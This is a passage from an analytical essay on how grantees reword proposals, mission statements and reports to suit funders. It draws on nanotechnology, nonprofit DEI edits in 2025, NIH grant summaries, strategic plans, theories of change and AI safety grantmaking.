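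New funding gave scientists a reason to adopt the nanotechnology label. The physicist Richard Jones, who took part in the field and advised a British funding agency, calls the funding "a clear incentive for these pre-existing fields to align themselves" with nanotechnology. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, adds that the fields had something to offer each other. Makers of fine powders already had products, such as sunscreen ingredients, which made the grander promises of other fields more credible, and they gained some glamour in return. Grodal and Granqvist (2014), in *Great Expectations*, found that people's emotional responses to talk about nanotechnology also affected whether they joined the field.

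Jones thinks many separate fields negotiated over the word and kept much of their original identity, so it is too simple to say that ordinary scientists stole it from the visionaries. Some of the physical sciences were also changing, from testing theories toward building devices, so the new label partly described a new kind of work. Jones presents this as a personal view, without systematic evidence.

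Many scientists also doubted that the original goal was achievable. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine would need to control many atoms at once to place just one, and that there would be no room for so many mechanical fingers. He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that the design did not need such fingers and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. Their 2003 exchange in *Chemical and Engineering News* helped mark the futurists' exclusion from mainstream nanotechnology, according to Granqvist and Laurila.

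Other objections concern how matter behaves at this scale. A comment on *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines, lists several. Parts could rearrange themselves spontaneously, friction would produce a lot of heat, and no filter would keep out every unwanted molecule, so such machines might work only in a vacuum at very low temperatures. The commenter replies that these problems would make the machines slower and less energy-efficient, but not impossible, and that self-copying machines could make up for their slowness in numbers. Nobody had built one by 2005, when both histories of the field end.

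If the critics were right, the field did well to drop its original goal, and the chemists who adopted its name put the money to better use. They didn't necessarily break any promise either, since someone who won a grant to study 50-nanometer particles and then studied them had done nanotechnology as the government program defined it. The gap was between those grants and the vision that had helped make the field popular, so an auditor checking projects one at a time would have missed it.

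### Mission statements and websites

A mission statement has more readers than a grant proposal, and donors, regulators and staff may each want something different from it. In *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, Brandtner (2021) examined whether nonprofits that wrote in the language of formal management also used its methods. The study compared survey responses about management from nonprofits in one large US metropolitan area with about five million words from their websites. An earlier conference abstract, *Managing the Magic*, describes the sample as 175 organizations, representative of public charities in the San Francisco Bay Area.

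Nonprofits' descriptions of themselves often didn't match how they were managed. Some presented themselves as more managerial than they were, particularly if their missions were tangible. Nonprofits with professional staff and regular evaluation embellished less. Others used management methods but played them down, and outside ratings made this more likely. *Managing the Magic* attributes such inconsistency to a conflict between outside pressure on charities to be methodical and the common view of charity as a matter of values.

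The study is good evidence that a nonprofit's website is an unreliable guide to its practices, including those the site doesn't mention. It doesn't show whether nonprofits pursue their stated missions, because it measured how they manage their work, not the work's purpose. Outside demands don't always lead to empty compliance. Horvath followed 200 Bay Area nonprofits from 2002 to 2016 and found that they went beyond the reporting and evaluation standards they resented (*Organizational Supererogation and the Transformation of Nonprofit Accountability*).

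In 2025 many US nonprofits rewrote their mission statements, and some scientists edited their NIH project summaries. President Trump had ordered the government to root out "illegal" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) efforts, which exposed organizations to investigations and funding cuts. That December, Ellis Simani of ProPublica reported that more than 1,000 charities had removed or toned down language about race, inequity or disadvantage in their tax filings. ProPublica compared each group's statement with the previous year's, searched for about 20 DEI-related terms and used AI to flag subtler edits. Reporters then reviewed the statements by hand. The article does not give the total number of charities compared, so the share that made such changes is unknown.

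Many of the edits replaced a specific description with a broader one. CodePath, which trains programmers, stopped naming Black, Latino and Indigenous students but still mentioned first-generation and low-income students. America On Tech cut a passage about the racial wealth gap and kept one about degrees and careers in technology. These groups chose what to mention much as the invented lab chose which application to mention, but they did it to avoid attention rather than attract it.

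Some organizations said they had changed only the words. The American Athletic Conference, a college sports league, called its edit "simply a change in words". The head of Galt Foundation, a staffing firm for people with disabilities, called its edit a business decision that did not change its mission. The National Association of Community Health Centers distinguished its actual mission from the statement on its tax form. But these are the organizations' own accounts, and nearly all the others declined to discuss their edits in depth. Some had also dropped diversity initiatives from their websites or changed the titles of senior staff, so their work may have changed.

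Some revised mission statements may have been more accurate than the ones they replaced. ProPublica found that DEI terms became noticeably more common in mission statements after George Floyd's murder in 2020. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The DEI Dilemma* describes PeerForward, a mentoring charity whose chief executive says that photos of students of color may have helped with fundraising in those years. But the charity had always focused on low-income, first-generation students, and in some states it mainly served white students. When it went back to describing its work in terms of income, its description may have become more accurate.

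About half of the charities that ProPublica identified reported no government funding, so fear of losing a federal grant can't explain all the edits. Some may have feared investigation or followed what similar groups were doing, which is closer to the diffuse pressure in Meyer and Rowan's theory than to a bargain with one funder. The Emancipator found that about 30 percent of disability organizations, many of which depend on federal money, appeared to have toned down their language. One had renamed its Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Committee the "Cultural Connections Committee".

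Foundations also reworded their own descriptions. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), a watchdog group, compared the home pages of 773 large US foundations in April 2025 with versions from before the November 2024 election. Nearly 10 percent had deleted or minimized references to race or gender, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. In examples from The NonProfit Times' *Concerns Spur Foundation Website Changes*, foundations cut "diverse" from a phrase about communities in need and replaced "Equity and diversity" with "Building social capital". NCRP's *Hiding In Plain Sight* (2025) reports that some foundations also removed their lists of grantees or cut information about them, which makes it harder for applicants to tell whether a foundation has changed its priorities or only its wording.

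New wording did not always protect the groups that adopted it. The Center for Workforce Inclusion, which helps older people find jobs, dropped a commitment to "especially" help low-income and disadvantaged adults and then renamed itself CWI Works. According to ProPublica, the White House still called it a "leftist, DEI-promoting" entity in May 2025 while proposing deep cuts to the federal program that funded much of its work. The administration later froze the program's funding, and CWI had to furlough some of its staff and many of the older job seekers it served.

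## How to tell rewording from real change: the NIH edits of 2025

A funder checking whether a group has changed its work usually starts with the group's proposals, reports and website. These are the texts the group has most reason to adapt, so a report that matches the proposal may only show that the same person wrote both. Records made for another purpose, such as enrollment counts from a clinical trial, are a better check. The European comparison of project descriptions with papers partly took this approach, but it did not follow individual teams.

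In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) followed individual projects through 2025, when the NIH asked grantees to remove diversity language from the descriptions of research it continued to fund. The invented lab added words to suit its funder and these grantees removed them, but in both cases the money kept coming, and the question is whether the research changed along with its description.

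### What the NIH asked grantees to change

NIH's *Staff Guidance Award Assessments for Alignment with Agency Priorities* (2025) required staff to review a project's aims for "DEI research activities or DEI language" before issuing any award. If a project used the language but did not support DEI activities, staff had to request a new application or progress report without that language. Xie and colleagues take this instruction from the complaint in the ACLU's *Salles v. National Institutes of Health* (2026), a class action against the agency.

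A federal court struck down the directives in June 2025, but the edits continued. In R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration*, the NIH program officer Jenna Norton, speaking in a personal capacity, describes spreadsheets of grants that an algorithm had flagged for their wording. Staff had to ask grantees to renegotiate the language before the grantees could get their money. According to *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, the reviews continued into fiscal year 2026.

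### Names that disappeared from funded projects

The NIH publishes a title, an abstract and a public health relevance statement for each year of a project. Xie and colleagues call these three texts together the summary. They paired the summaries from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 for 37,790 continuing awards so they could compare each project with itself.

They then used records that the 2025 reviews did not govern to look for evidence of whom each project studied. These were enrollment in linked clinical trials, the trials' eligibility criteria, and the subject headings the National Library of Medicine assigned to the project's papers. They ignored headings on papers published after 2021 because the library then switched to automated indexing. The records are only partly independent, since scientists report the trial data themselves. Many projects have no trials and few indexed papers, so only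 about a fifth of the edited cases had enough records to test.

Before the edits, the populations named in summaries tended to match the people enrolled, at least in the 2 percent of new awards whose trials had posted enrollment data. Among those awards, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher when the title named Black populations than when the summary did not mention them. It was 30 points higher when the name appeared only elsewhere in the summary.

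Xie and colleagues found 5,461 summaries from 2024 that contained at least one of 235 terms the NIH later used for screening. By 2025, 39.7 percent of them had lost every listed term, compared with 0.08 percent (4 of 5,242) over the previous year. Only 2.4 percent of summaries that used a listed word solely in an incidental sense, as in "a minority of cells", lost it, so the edits were not a blind search-and-replace.

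According to the class action, the NIH built its screening tool from words that were common in the grants it terminated in 2025. Xie and colleagues therefore used the 235 terms only to describe the edits, and based their tests on a list that Senate committee staff had published in October 2024. After accounting for the text around a population's name, they found that whether a project really studied that population barely helped predict whether the name stayed in the text. That test covers only 332 cases and can't rule out a moderate link.

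Removing the names of racial and ethnic populations from project summaries affected the NIH's own spending reports. NIH software sorts awards by their text into more than 300 spending categories, which the agency reports to Congress. Among continuing projects in the category for racial and ethnic minority health research, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category in 2025. Only 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population stayed in it, although the NIH was still funding them.

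Most of the projects that lost the category had belonged in it. Reviewers who could not see the category looked at 50 of these projects chosen at random and judged that 42 had met its definition in 2024. Published spending on minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in a year. Part of that fall came from editing, but readers could not tell this from the totals.

### Whether the research changed too

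If the edits changed only the wording, the linked trials should have carried on as before. Xie and colleagues followed the trials from January 2025 to September 2026. In the table's column on new trials, a project that named two populations counts twice.

| Summary in 2025 | Registered a new trial naming the population | Active trials that stopped early | Trials that dropped the population from their eligibility criteria |
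|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.2% (28 of 452) | 2.5% (13 of 529) | 4.8% (5 of 105) |
| Edited, population still named | 12.4% (22 of 177) | 0.7% (1 of 141) | 8.5% (5 of 59) |
| Population's name removed | 6.4% (13 of 204) | 4.5% (8 of 179) | 15.6% (7 of 45) |

New trials naming the population were about as common after a summary dropped the name (6.4 percent) as when the summary stayed the same (6.2 percent). The similar rates look like research continuing under a new description, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is wide compared with the rates themselves, running from −3.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

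Unchanged summaries may also be the wrong comparison, because the NIH may have reviewed those projects less closely. Among projects with edited summaries, 12.4 percent of those that kept the name registered such a trial, nearly twice the rate of those that dropped it. The difference is barely statistically significant. The figures on eligibility criteria also suggest some real change, but they come from only a handful of trials.

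Reviewers compared the 2024 and 2025 summaries of 70 projects whose summaries had dropped a population's name. In 49 of them, the edit changed an aim, exposure, outcome or intervention concerning the population. In 20 it changed only the wording, and one summary was too different to compare. The reviewers agreed only moderately on this question, and the researcher who designed the study settled their disagreements. The reviewers also judged that 63 of the 70 new summaries, read alone, no longer met the definition of minority health research, so the software had classified the new text correctly.

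A rewritten aim only describes the work, but it can bind the scientist. In a November notice, NIH (2025) reminded grantees that renegotiated aims, objectives, titles and abstracts are terms of the award, and that it can terminate the grants of those who don't comply. A scientist who accepted a new aim but continued the old study would have gone beyond rewording to policy-practice decoupling.

Some edits are hard to classify even with full access to the project. In December, NIH (2025) advised staff that they could probably renegotiate a grant if measurable concepts could replace terms such as "health equity". Researchers who replaced that term with "distance to the nearest clinic" might be describing their old plan more exactly, or they might have narrowed the study to one cause of poor health.

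There is little evidence that the original research was still going on. Xie and colleagues had strong evidence of earlier work on the population for 17 of the projects that lost the category. Two reviewers agreed that 7 of these projects had records from 2025 and 2026 showing research that met the category's definition. For 5 of the 7, the evidence was a trial that a public registry still listed as active. None of the 7 had a paper that clearly reported work from 2025 or later.

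In the random sample of 50, only 9 projects had recent records of such research, and 8 of those 9 were reporting work from before 2025. But only 3 of the 10 comparison projects that had kept the category had recent records of it, so a lack of records is weak evidence that the work had stopped. Xie and colleagues conclude that the edited record cannot show whether the research changed too. Their study is strong evidence that the official count depended on the wording of the summaries, but the research behind most of the edited summaries could have stayed the same or changed a great deal.

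### How to check other grantees

A foundation could use the same approach on its own grantees, but it would need dated copies of each group's descriptions because new versions often replace old ones. The NIH's public files don't record when someone edited a summary. Among awards with listed terms that went out before President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, 22.8 percent of summaries had changed, probably through later edits. Such edits may help explain why BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports that diversity-related words halved between October and November 2024, before the new policy existed. The same research compared 1,967 grants with their own earlier versions and found that these words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words.

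Counting words can also make a change in wording look like a change of subject. The number of NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in their titles or abstracts fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, according to an analysis by the news site Grist, published in Government Executive (2026). Over the same period, "extreme weather" became more common. Some scientists apparently just switched phrases, though the NSF also approved fewer climate grants.

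A comparison group helps to show what would have changed anyway. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) compares working papers by economists at US universities that depend more on federal money with papers by economists at those that depend less. Until 2025, the two groups followed similar trends in the share of papers that discussed gender, race or the environment using words the government later flagged. That share then fell by about 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. This is a large drop, since only about 11 percent of all the papers in the study used flagged words to discuss these topics.

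Rohner and colleagues tested whether economists had dropped topics or only words by having a language model judge each abstract's subject without seeing the list of flagged words. Flagged words about the environment became less common, but abstracts on the topic remained about as common. That fits rewording, although the estimates are imprecise. For gender and race, the test could not distinguish rewording from a change of topic, because 85 percent of papers on those topics had used a flagged word.

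Research also changes more slowly than the words used to describe it. A scientist can edit a summary in a day, but a trial registered in 2025 probably took months or years to plan, and papers have a similar lag. Xie and colleagues could follow trials for only about 20 months.

A funder's portfolio can also change because different groups enter and leave it. Minority health funding fell by $554 million among the grants that Xie and colleagues analyzed. Just under half of the decline came from turnover: projects that left the data had accounted for $577 million, while new ones added only $312 million. Continuing projects that had dropped a population's name made up about a fifth of the decline. Most of the rest came from other continuing projects that were no longer counted as minority health.

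Looking only at continuing projects misses those that lost their funding. Among awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 47 percent appeared in a list of terminations at some point, against 5 percent of all awards. The NIH may since have reinstated most of them. Xie and colleagues still found a gap of 38 percentage points after adjusting for how many listed terms an award contained, so changing the wording might not have saved these projects.

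### The invented lab before and after its grant

Suppose the invented robustness lab promised to spend half its staff time on new experiments designed to study catastrophic risk, such as tests of grid-control software. Two years later, an analyst wants to know whether it did. The lab's timesheets for the foundation are suspect for the same reason as its reports, so the analyst estimates staff time from computing logs and internal calendars. Outside readers sort the lab's papers by their experiments, ignoring the introductions. The analyst also collects figures from similar labs that narrowly missed funding in the same call.

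| | Year before the grant | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's project descriptions that mention catastrophic risk | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| The lab's staff time on the new experiments | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| The lab's papers on the new experiments | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Comparison labs' staff time on similar experiments | 5% | 8% | 12% |

By the second year, the lab had redirected 15 percent of its staff time, or 1.2 of its eight people, and reworded the description of much of its other work. The descriptions alone would suggest that the lab had almost completely changed direction, and a count of its papers after one year would show no change.

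The lab promised 50 percent and reached 20, so we can tell without the comparison labs that it did not keep its promise. The shortfall is policy-practice decoupling, whatever the reason for it.

The comparison labs moved 7 points without the grant, perhaps because the topic had become fashionable. That leaves 8 points in the second year and 2 in the first as the likely effect of the grant. In a lab of eight people, this adds up to 0.8 person-years of redirected work over the two years. There are too few papers to confirm the estimate, since a single paper moves their share from zero to 17 percent.

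A lab that already spent 60 percent of its time on such experiments would have had a better second-year figure through selection alone.

A grant can be valuable for sustaining existing work as well as for redirecting it. The invented lab's earlier funding was running out, so the grant may have kept eight people doing robustness research that would otherwise have stopped. The comparison could leave out this benefit if labs that didn't get the grant closed and left no records.

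### What interviews add

Records rarely show why people changed a project, or which projects they decided not to propose. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 scientists and surveyed 82 whose NIH grants had come under political attack in 2003. One described a proposal that the team set aside because of the political climate after reviewers had commented on it, so it would not have appeared in a list of funded grants.

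Interviews can also reveal disagreement about what counts as a change. Most of the scientists Kempner interviewed described removing controversial words as cosmetic. A few said that NIH officers' suggestions sometimes went further, and one said they could amount to "doing a different project".

Besides being reluctant to admit that politics changed their research, scientists may misremember. Kempner collected their accounts two to three years after the controversy, and later successes and failures could have affected what they recalled, although some checked their own files. The people who agree to talk may also be unusual. Three scientists declined because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic about taking part. Kempner therefore thinks the study could have understated self-censorship and overstated how often the attacks strengthened scientists'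 resolve.

Even honest and accurate accounts can conflict. In the invented lab, the director might spend most days on the grid-control study and report that the grant transformed the lab. A junior researcher whose experiments never changed might report that the grant made no difference. The analyst would need the calendars to see how much of the lab's work each account described.

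## Strategic plans and theories of change written for donors

Funders often want to know how a project fits into a larger plan. They may ask for a strategic plan, which sets out an organization's goals for the next few years and how it will pursue them, or a theory of change, which sets out the steps and assumptions that connect an activity to its goal. Staff can write either document to win a grant and never open it again, but they can also end up using a document they first wrote for the funder.

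### What became of strategic plans in the San Francisco Bay Area

Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, studied what nonprofits did with their strategic plans. They contacted a random 264 of the 7,106 operating charities in ten Bay Area counties that filed tax forms in 2000, and interviewed the leaders of 200. About half of these groups had annual budgets below $200,000. Ninety-three of the 200 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. They excluded 13 whose directors knew or revealed too little about the plan, and coded the other 80 interviews.

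In 71 of the 80, the director gave what the study calls an opportunistic reason for planning, meaning the plan met an outside demand or solved an immediate problem. The demand often came from a funder. One director recalled that a program director at the Hewlett Foundation, who believed in planning, said the group needed a plan: "So we did it, of course." But the category also covers internal problems, such as the lack of a personnel policy, so fewer than 71 may have planned to satisfy a funder. Directors could give several reasons. Twenty-three wanted to revisit their group's mission, and 12 saw planning as an ordinary part of management.

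In 24 of the organizations, the plan did not change daily work. Bromley and colleagues call this symbolic adoption, a form of policy-practice decoupling. The director of a youth center said of planning, "I think it's helpful because it's what other people want." Others had meant to carry out their plans but couldn't. The leader of an infertility support group thought the group had made decisions, but it then found it could not afford to hire anyone.

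In 49 organizations, planning became a routine that changed regular work. The researchers call this "symbolic implementation" because planning sends a signal to people inside and outside the organization, not because they consider it superficial. They classify it as means-ends decoupling because, they argue, nobody could show whether planning helped these organizations achieve their missions.

The data don't fully support that label. The researchers applied it to a group if planning had become part of the group's work. They did not measure whether clients were better off, so some of the 49 plans may have helped a great deal. The claim that planning was decoupled from the mission rests on a general argument that the effects of management in a charity are hard to trace.

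An organization could also move from one outcome to the other. The youth center had once put a lot of time into its plan because a local commission required one for a grant, but a few years later the director was just updating the document about once a year. Eight organizations were moving between the two outcomes, and at least seven of the 80 fitted neither.

| Share of organizations | Plan left daily work untouched (24) | Planning became routine (49) |
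|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic reason for planning | 88% | 90% |
| Managerial reason | 4% | 22% |
| Reason tied to the mission | 33% | 24% |
| People beyond the director and board took part | 67% | 90% |
| Planned at regular intervals | 38% | 69% |
| Leader in the job two years or less | 50% | 31% |

The first row, which matters most for funders, shows that opportunistic reasons were about equally common in both groups, so a plan that began as a response to a funder was not obviously more likely to go unused. Wide participation and regular planning were much more common where planning became routine. That doesn't prove that involving staff makes a plan more likely to be used, because a director who already intends to use the plan has more reason to involve them.

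Bromley and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that were associated with each outcome. Planning became routine in groups that had a managerial reason to plan and were either older than most or hurt by the economic downturn of 2002–04. Plans went unused where a new director planned without involving others, or where an older group in financial trouble planned irregularly and without wide participation. The two patterns for routine planning cover only eight and seven of the 49 organizations, and the two for unused plans cover only five and four of the 24. The researchers don't claim that these patterns show causes.

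The coding was only moderately reliable. Two of the researchers checked a random fifth of the sample and agreed on the reasons for planning 84 percent of the time, but on what became of the plan only 74 percent. Two people sorting plans at random in the proportions 24 to 49 would agree about 56 percent of the time.

The share of plans that didn't affect daily work may be higher than 30 percent. That figure omits 13 interviews in which directors couldn't describe the plan, and those directors probably don't use it much. If all 13 plans were unused, the share would be 40 percent. Directors may also overstate how much their staff use a plan, and the study rarely asked the staff.

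*Internal and External Determinants of Formal Plans in the Nonprofit Sector*, a related analysis of 200 Bay Area nonprofits, examined which groups had formal plans. Size and capacity mattered, but less so for groups with links to outside institutions that expect formal management. This fits the directors' accounts of outside demand, since a small group with such links may write a plan that its size alone would not require.

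### Where theories of change came from

Evaluators developed the theory of change to study programs that were hard to test in other ways. In the early 1990s, American foundations were paying for community initiatives that tried to improve schools, jobs, housing and health care in a poor neighborhood all at once. Evaluators could not randomly assign whole neighborhoods to these programs, and a rise in local employment could have many causes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), a paper in an Aspen Institute volume, Weiss proposed that evaluators test the reasoning behind a program one step at a time.

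Weiss gave the example of a program that teaches job skills and work habits to disadvantaged young people. For it to succeed, the young people have to hear about it, sign up, attend and learn. Employers then have to have jobs in the right trades and hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay in those jobs. If employment does not rise, an evaluator who has followed each step can tell whether the trainees dropped out or finished the course and found no work.

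In *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, written three years later and also for the Aspen Institute, Connell and Kubisch (1998) described how to write such a theory. A group starts with the long-term outcome it wants and works backward through intermediate and early outcomes to the activities that should produce them. The group then checks whether it has the resources. They argue that a good theory is plausible, doable and specific enough to test.

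Most later theories of change have similar parts. Vogel's (2012) *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* found general agreement that a theory of change should cover the context, the long-term change and who benefits from it, the sequence of steps, and the assumptions behind them. A diagram and a short text usually summarize these parts.

The middle steps are the hardest to write. Long-term goals are usually broad enough that nobody objects, and staff know roughly what they will do next month. But when Connell and Kubisch asked community groups what they would be doing in the fifth year, a common answer was "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." The middle steps can also cause conflict. People in a school district can all support better results for children and still disagree about the layoffs that a particular plan requires.

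### A theory of change for an AI safety training program

Suppose a new group teaches AI safety research to 40 people with technical degrees in a three-month course. It tells funders that training more researchers will reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, a claim that involves at least six causal steps.

| Step | Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people enroll | The course attracts people who are not already on their way into the field | Most participants already had offers of safety jobs |
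| They learn to do research | Three months is long enough | Outside readers rate their projects no higher than those of applicants who narrowly missed a place |
| They take safety jobs | Lack of training was what kept them out | Applicants who narrowly missed a place get such jobs just as often |
| The field gains researchers | Graduates do not simply take jobs from equally good candidates | Employers say they would have hired someone just as good |
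| Their research makes AI systems safer | Developers use the results, which do not mainly make AI more powerful | After five years, no developer has used any of the work |
| Catastrophe becomes less likely | The problems they work on are among those that could cause one | Later evidence shows that the main dangers lie elsewhere |

The group might report that 30 of its 40 graduates, or 75 percent, now work in AI safety. But suppose 18 of the 40 applicants who narrowly missed a place also found safety jobs. The course then probably accounts for about 12 of the 30. If half of those 12 took jobs that someone equally good would have filled, the field has gained six researchers. The 75 percent figure would be accurate but would greatly overstate what the course added.

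The group could check the first four assumptions within a year or two by following applicants and talking to employers. The fifth would take longer, and the sixth may be impossible to test before it is too late. A group that uses its theory to plan would want to know which assumptions are weakest, but one writing only to win a grant has a reason to leave the weak ones out or to sound equally confident about all six.

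### Planning tool and donor requirement

Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) began using theories of change formally in 2010 and commissioned Vogel's review, which drew on 40 interviews with staff at 25 organizations, including nine donor agencies. Interviewees felt strongly that a theory of change would quickly become a compliance exercise if donors made it mandatory.

Donors already required a logical framework, or logframe, when interest in theories of change grew. This table links a project's activities to its expected results and lists the assumptions. Many people told Vogel that the logframe was meant to prompt careful analysis but had become a superficial part of the contract. Theories of change attracted interest partly as a way to bring that analysis back.

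By 2014, most donors required a theory of change, according to *Theories of Change in International Development* (Valters, 2014). Valters had already suggested in *Can theories of change reflect the realities of international development?* (2013) that requiring a theory of change could work against its purpose.

For the 2014 paper, Valters studied the Asia Foundation, an American nonprofit that works in 18 Asian countries. In Sri Lanka it had supported community mediation for more than 20 years, mainly to improve access to justice. Its theory of change also claimed that mediation improved social harmony and relations between the state and society, with little evidence for either. State-society relations were a strategic priority for DFID, which funded the work, and the Foundation used them to justify all its programs under the same DFID agreement.

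The Foundation's claims did not come only from its donor, although the changes look like rewording. In Nepal, staff widened their claims about mediation partly because reports from project sites described effects they had not expected. Staff in the Philippines valued the exercise, and one program director there said he might go through three versions of a theory in a day. Other offices returned to their theories mostly because they had to submit them to DFID.

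One sign an outsider can use to tell how a group uses its theory is whether the group wrote it before the activity began. Connell and Kubisch wanted theories in advance because people are good at constructing a convincing story once they know how things turned out. The hypothetical robustness lab planned its experiments before it wrote about power grids, so the power-grid argument can't have shaped them. A theory written later can still be useful. The Asia Foundation's theory came too late to guide the design of a mediation program that was already 20 years old, but the foundation could use it to decide what to do next.

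A theory meant for planning should also include results that would prove it wrong. Weiss warned that a theory may be too general to test unless its authors make clear both what they are assuming and what they are not. In Timor-Leste, an academic adviser deliberately wrote the Asia Foundation's theory in abstract terms, as a long-term vision for the country. Such a theory is hard to contradict and gives staff little help in choosing between projects.

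Revisions can also suggest that a theory of change is guiding the work, depending on what prompted them. In *Theories of Change* (2015), Valters describes theories that organizations write at the start of a project and then leave "gathering dust on a shelf". The Asia Foundation tried to avoid this in a later partnership with the Australian government. Its staff regularly reviewed recent events, decisions and setbacks and reconsidered their theories in light of them. Valters recommends keeping the old versions, which would also let an outsider see what changed.

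A job training program that rewrites its theory of change after finding that rejected applicants get jobs anyway has learned something, but if it does so after a funder announces new priorities, and the course stays the same, it has probably only changed the wording. Some groups avoid revising their theory because they worry about a donor's reaction. Asia Foundation staff, for example, had sometimes committed to a theory in funding documents, and changing it could have caused trouble.

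The most convincing sign that a group uses its plan or theory of change is a decision it would not otherwise have made. The director of a Bay Area soup kitchen told Bromley and colleagues that its planning included asking whether the community still needed it. Few groups will question their own existence, but one that uses its theory should be able to name a project it dropped or changed because an assumption failed. Asking a junior employee about the plan is a good check, since plans were more likely to become routine when people beyond the director and board helped to write them. The employee doesn't need to have memorized the document. In Timor-Leste, junior staff could not always give the details of the theory but understood what the program was trying to do.

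### What AI safety funders ask for

At least some AI safety funders treat the theory of change as an important part of an application. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists it first among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. The fund wants applicants to have a concrete idea of how their work could help make the arrival of powerful AI safe or otherwise reduce AI risk. But it will fund a project with a vaguer theory if its managers think the project is good enough.

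One of the fund's managers investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which it says is probably between 2.5 and 3. The score covers the whole application, so a strong track record can presumably make up for a weak theory of change. The managers also hold a broad range of views about the dangers of AI, so applicants have no single view to match. Both features should make it less useful to reword an application, although applicants still have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

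When Coefficient Giving's staff reshape a proposal, they may also reshape its theory of change. In 2026 a former grantmaker there described giving applicants feedback on their theories of change, and said the job also involves judging whether a team can carry out a plan that looks sound on paper. Such feedback can improve a project, especially if the grantmaker knows the field better than the applicant. But an applicant who adds a step the grantmaker suggested may do so because they agree with it or only because they want the money.

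Applicants may also have to guess the funder's theory of change. Based on conversations with grantmakers at major AI safety funders, Kim (2026) reports in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that these funders don't seem to have an explicit written strategy to evaluate proposals against. Kim, who is working on a course for grantmakers, argues that current applications combine too many jobs, because applicants have to diagnose what the field needs, design a project to meet that need and nominate themselves to run it.

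Kim proposes that funders hire strategists to write down how they think AI safety can succeed and which projects that requires. Funders would publish detailed plans, and applicants would only have to show that they could carry one out. Applicants would have less room for rewording because they would no longer supply the argument that connects the project to the goal. But they could copy the funder's strategy more easily, and those who took on a published plan might not believe in it, so the funder would have to watch for policy-practice decoupling after the award.

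Funders can also accept ideas from people who don't want to run the project. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, does this in its Launch Sequence program. According to Kim, it pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, then helps find funding and someone to lead the project. A person who will not receive the grant has less reason to present existing work as the answer to a new problem.

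Commenters on Kim's post also wanted to change how the field matches ideas with people. Dawn Drescher described pitching ideas for five to eight years, hoping someone else would take them up. Another commenter, damc4, thought funders trusted credentials and references too much, and suggested they pay for finished work instead because it is easier to judge than a promise. That would make a theory of change less important at the start, though a group with no savings would still need money to do the work. These are only two commenters, and neither discusses theories of change directly.

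### Whether a required document can still improve thinking

A theory of change can help a group even if it is written only because a funder asks. Staff who have never discussed why their program should work may find that they disagree. Weiss imagined a preschool teacher who gives children unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants them to earn approval by learning numbers and colors. Writing down the theory would expose that conflict. Some of the program developers Weiss worked with found this kind of exercise as valuable as the evaluation that followed.

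Several Asia Foundation staff told Valters something similar. The program director in the Philippines said his office used the approach mainly because it was the "flavour of the month" with donors, but added, "I'm a convert as I've found it useful". The Foundation's representative in Cambodia recalled a group of young people who wanted money for an online campaign against illegal logging. He said he would have had concerns about the idea anyway, but working with theories of change had led him to ask deeper questions.

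This is weak evidence that the requirement improves programs, because it comes from people describing their own thinking, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no theory of change. Valters also warns that a theory built on thin or selective evidence can give people false confidence that someone has examined the program critically. The Bay Area results support part of the defense. Of the 49 groups that made planning routine, 44 had an opportunistic reason for it, so a self-interested start doesn't prevent a plan from coming into use. The results don't show whether using the plan helped.

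The conditions donors set when requesting a theory of change probably matter. The director in the Philippines said the exercise worked partly because his office never had to publish the result, while colleagues in Sri Lanka thought the process would be sounder without the donor. A funder could let applicants keep their full theory private and ask only for its weakest assumption and what they would do if that assumption failed. Applicants would then have less reason to hide their doubts, though the funder would see less of their reasoning.

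The funder could also ask only shortlisted applicants for a theory of change. If 100 groups apply for ten grants and each spends three days writing one, they spend 300 working days, 270 of them at groups that won't get a grant. Asking only 20 finalists would cut the total to 60. Groups that miss the shortlist would lose any benefit the exercise might have brought, but they could still write a theory of change for their own use.

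## Outcome measurement and reporting to satisfy funders

Once a group has its grant, the funder asks what the money achieved rather than what the group plans to do. The group usually answers with a report it writes about itself, using measures it has largely chosen.

Suppose the hypothetical AI safety course runs for a second year, again with 40 students, and its funder asks for a report on outcomes. Outcomes are the changes a program brings about, such as new researchers, while outputs are the things it produces, such as classes. The director most wants to know whether the graduates' research makes AI safer, but nobody can count that, so the director uses the share of graduates with jobs in AI safety. A year after the course, an employee emails all 40 graduates. Of the 32 who reply, 24 have such jobs, and the group reports a placement rate of 75 percent. A program officer at the foundation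 reads the report and files it. Six months later the foundation renews the grant, mainly because the program officer thinks well of the staff.

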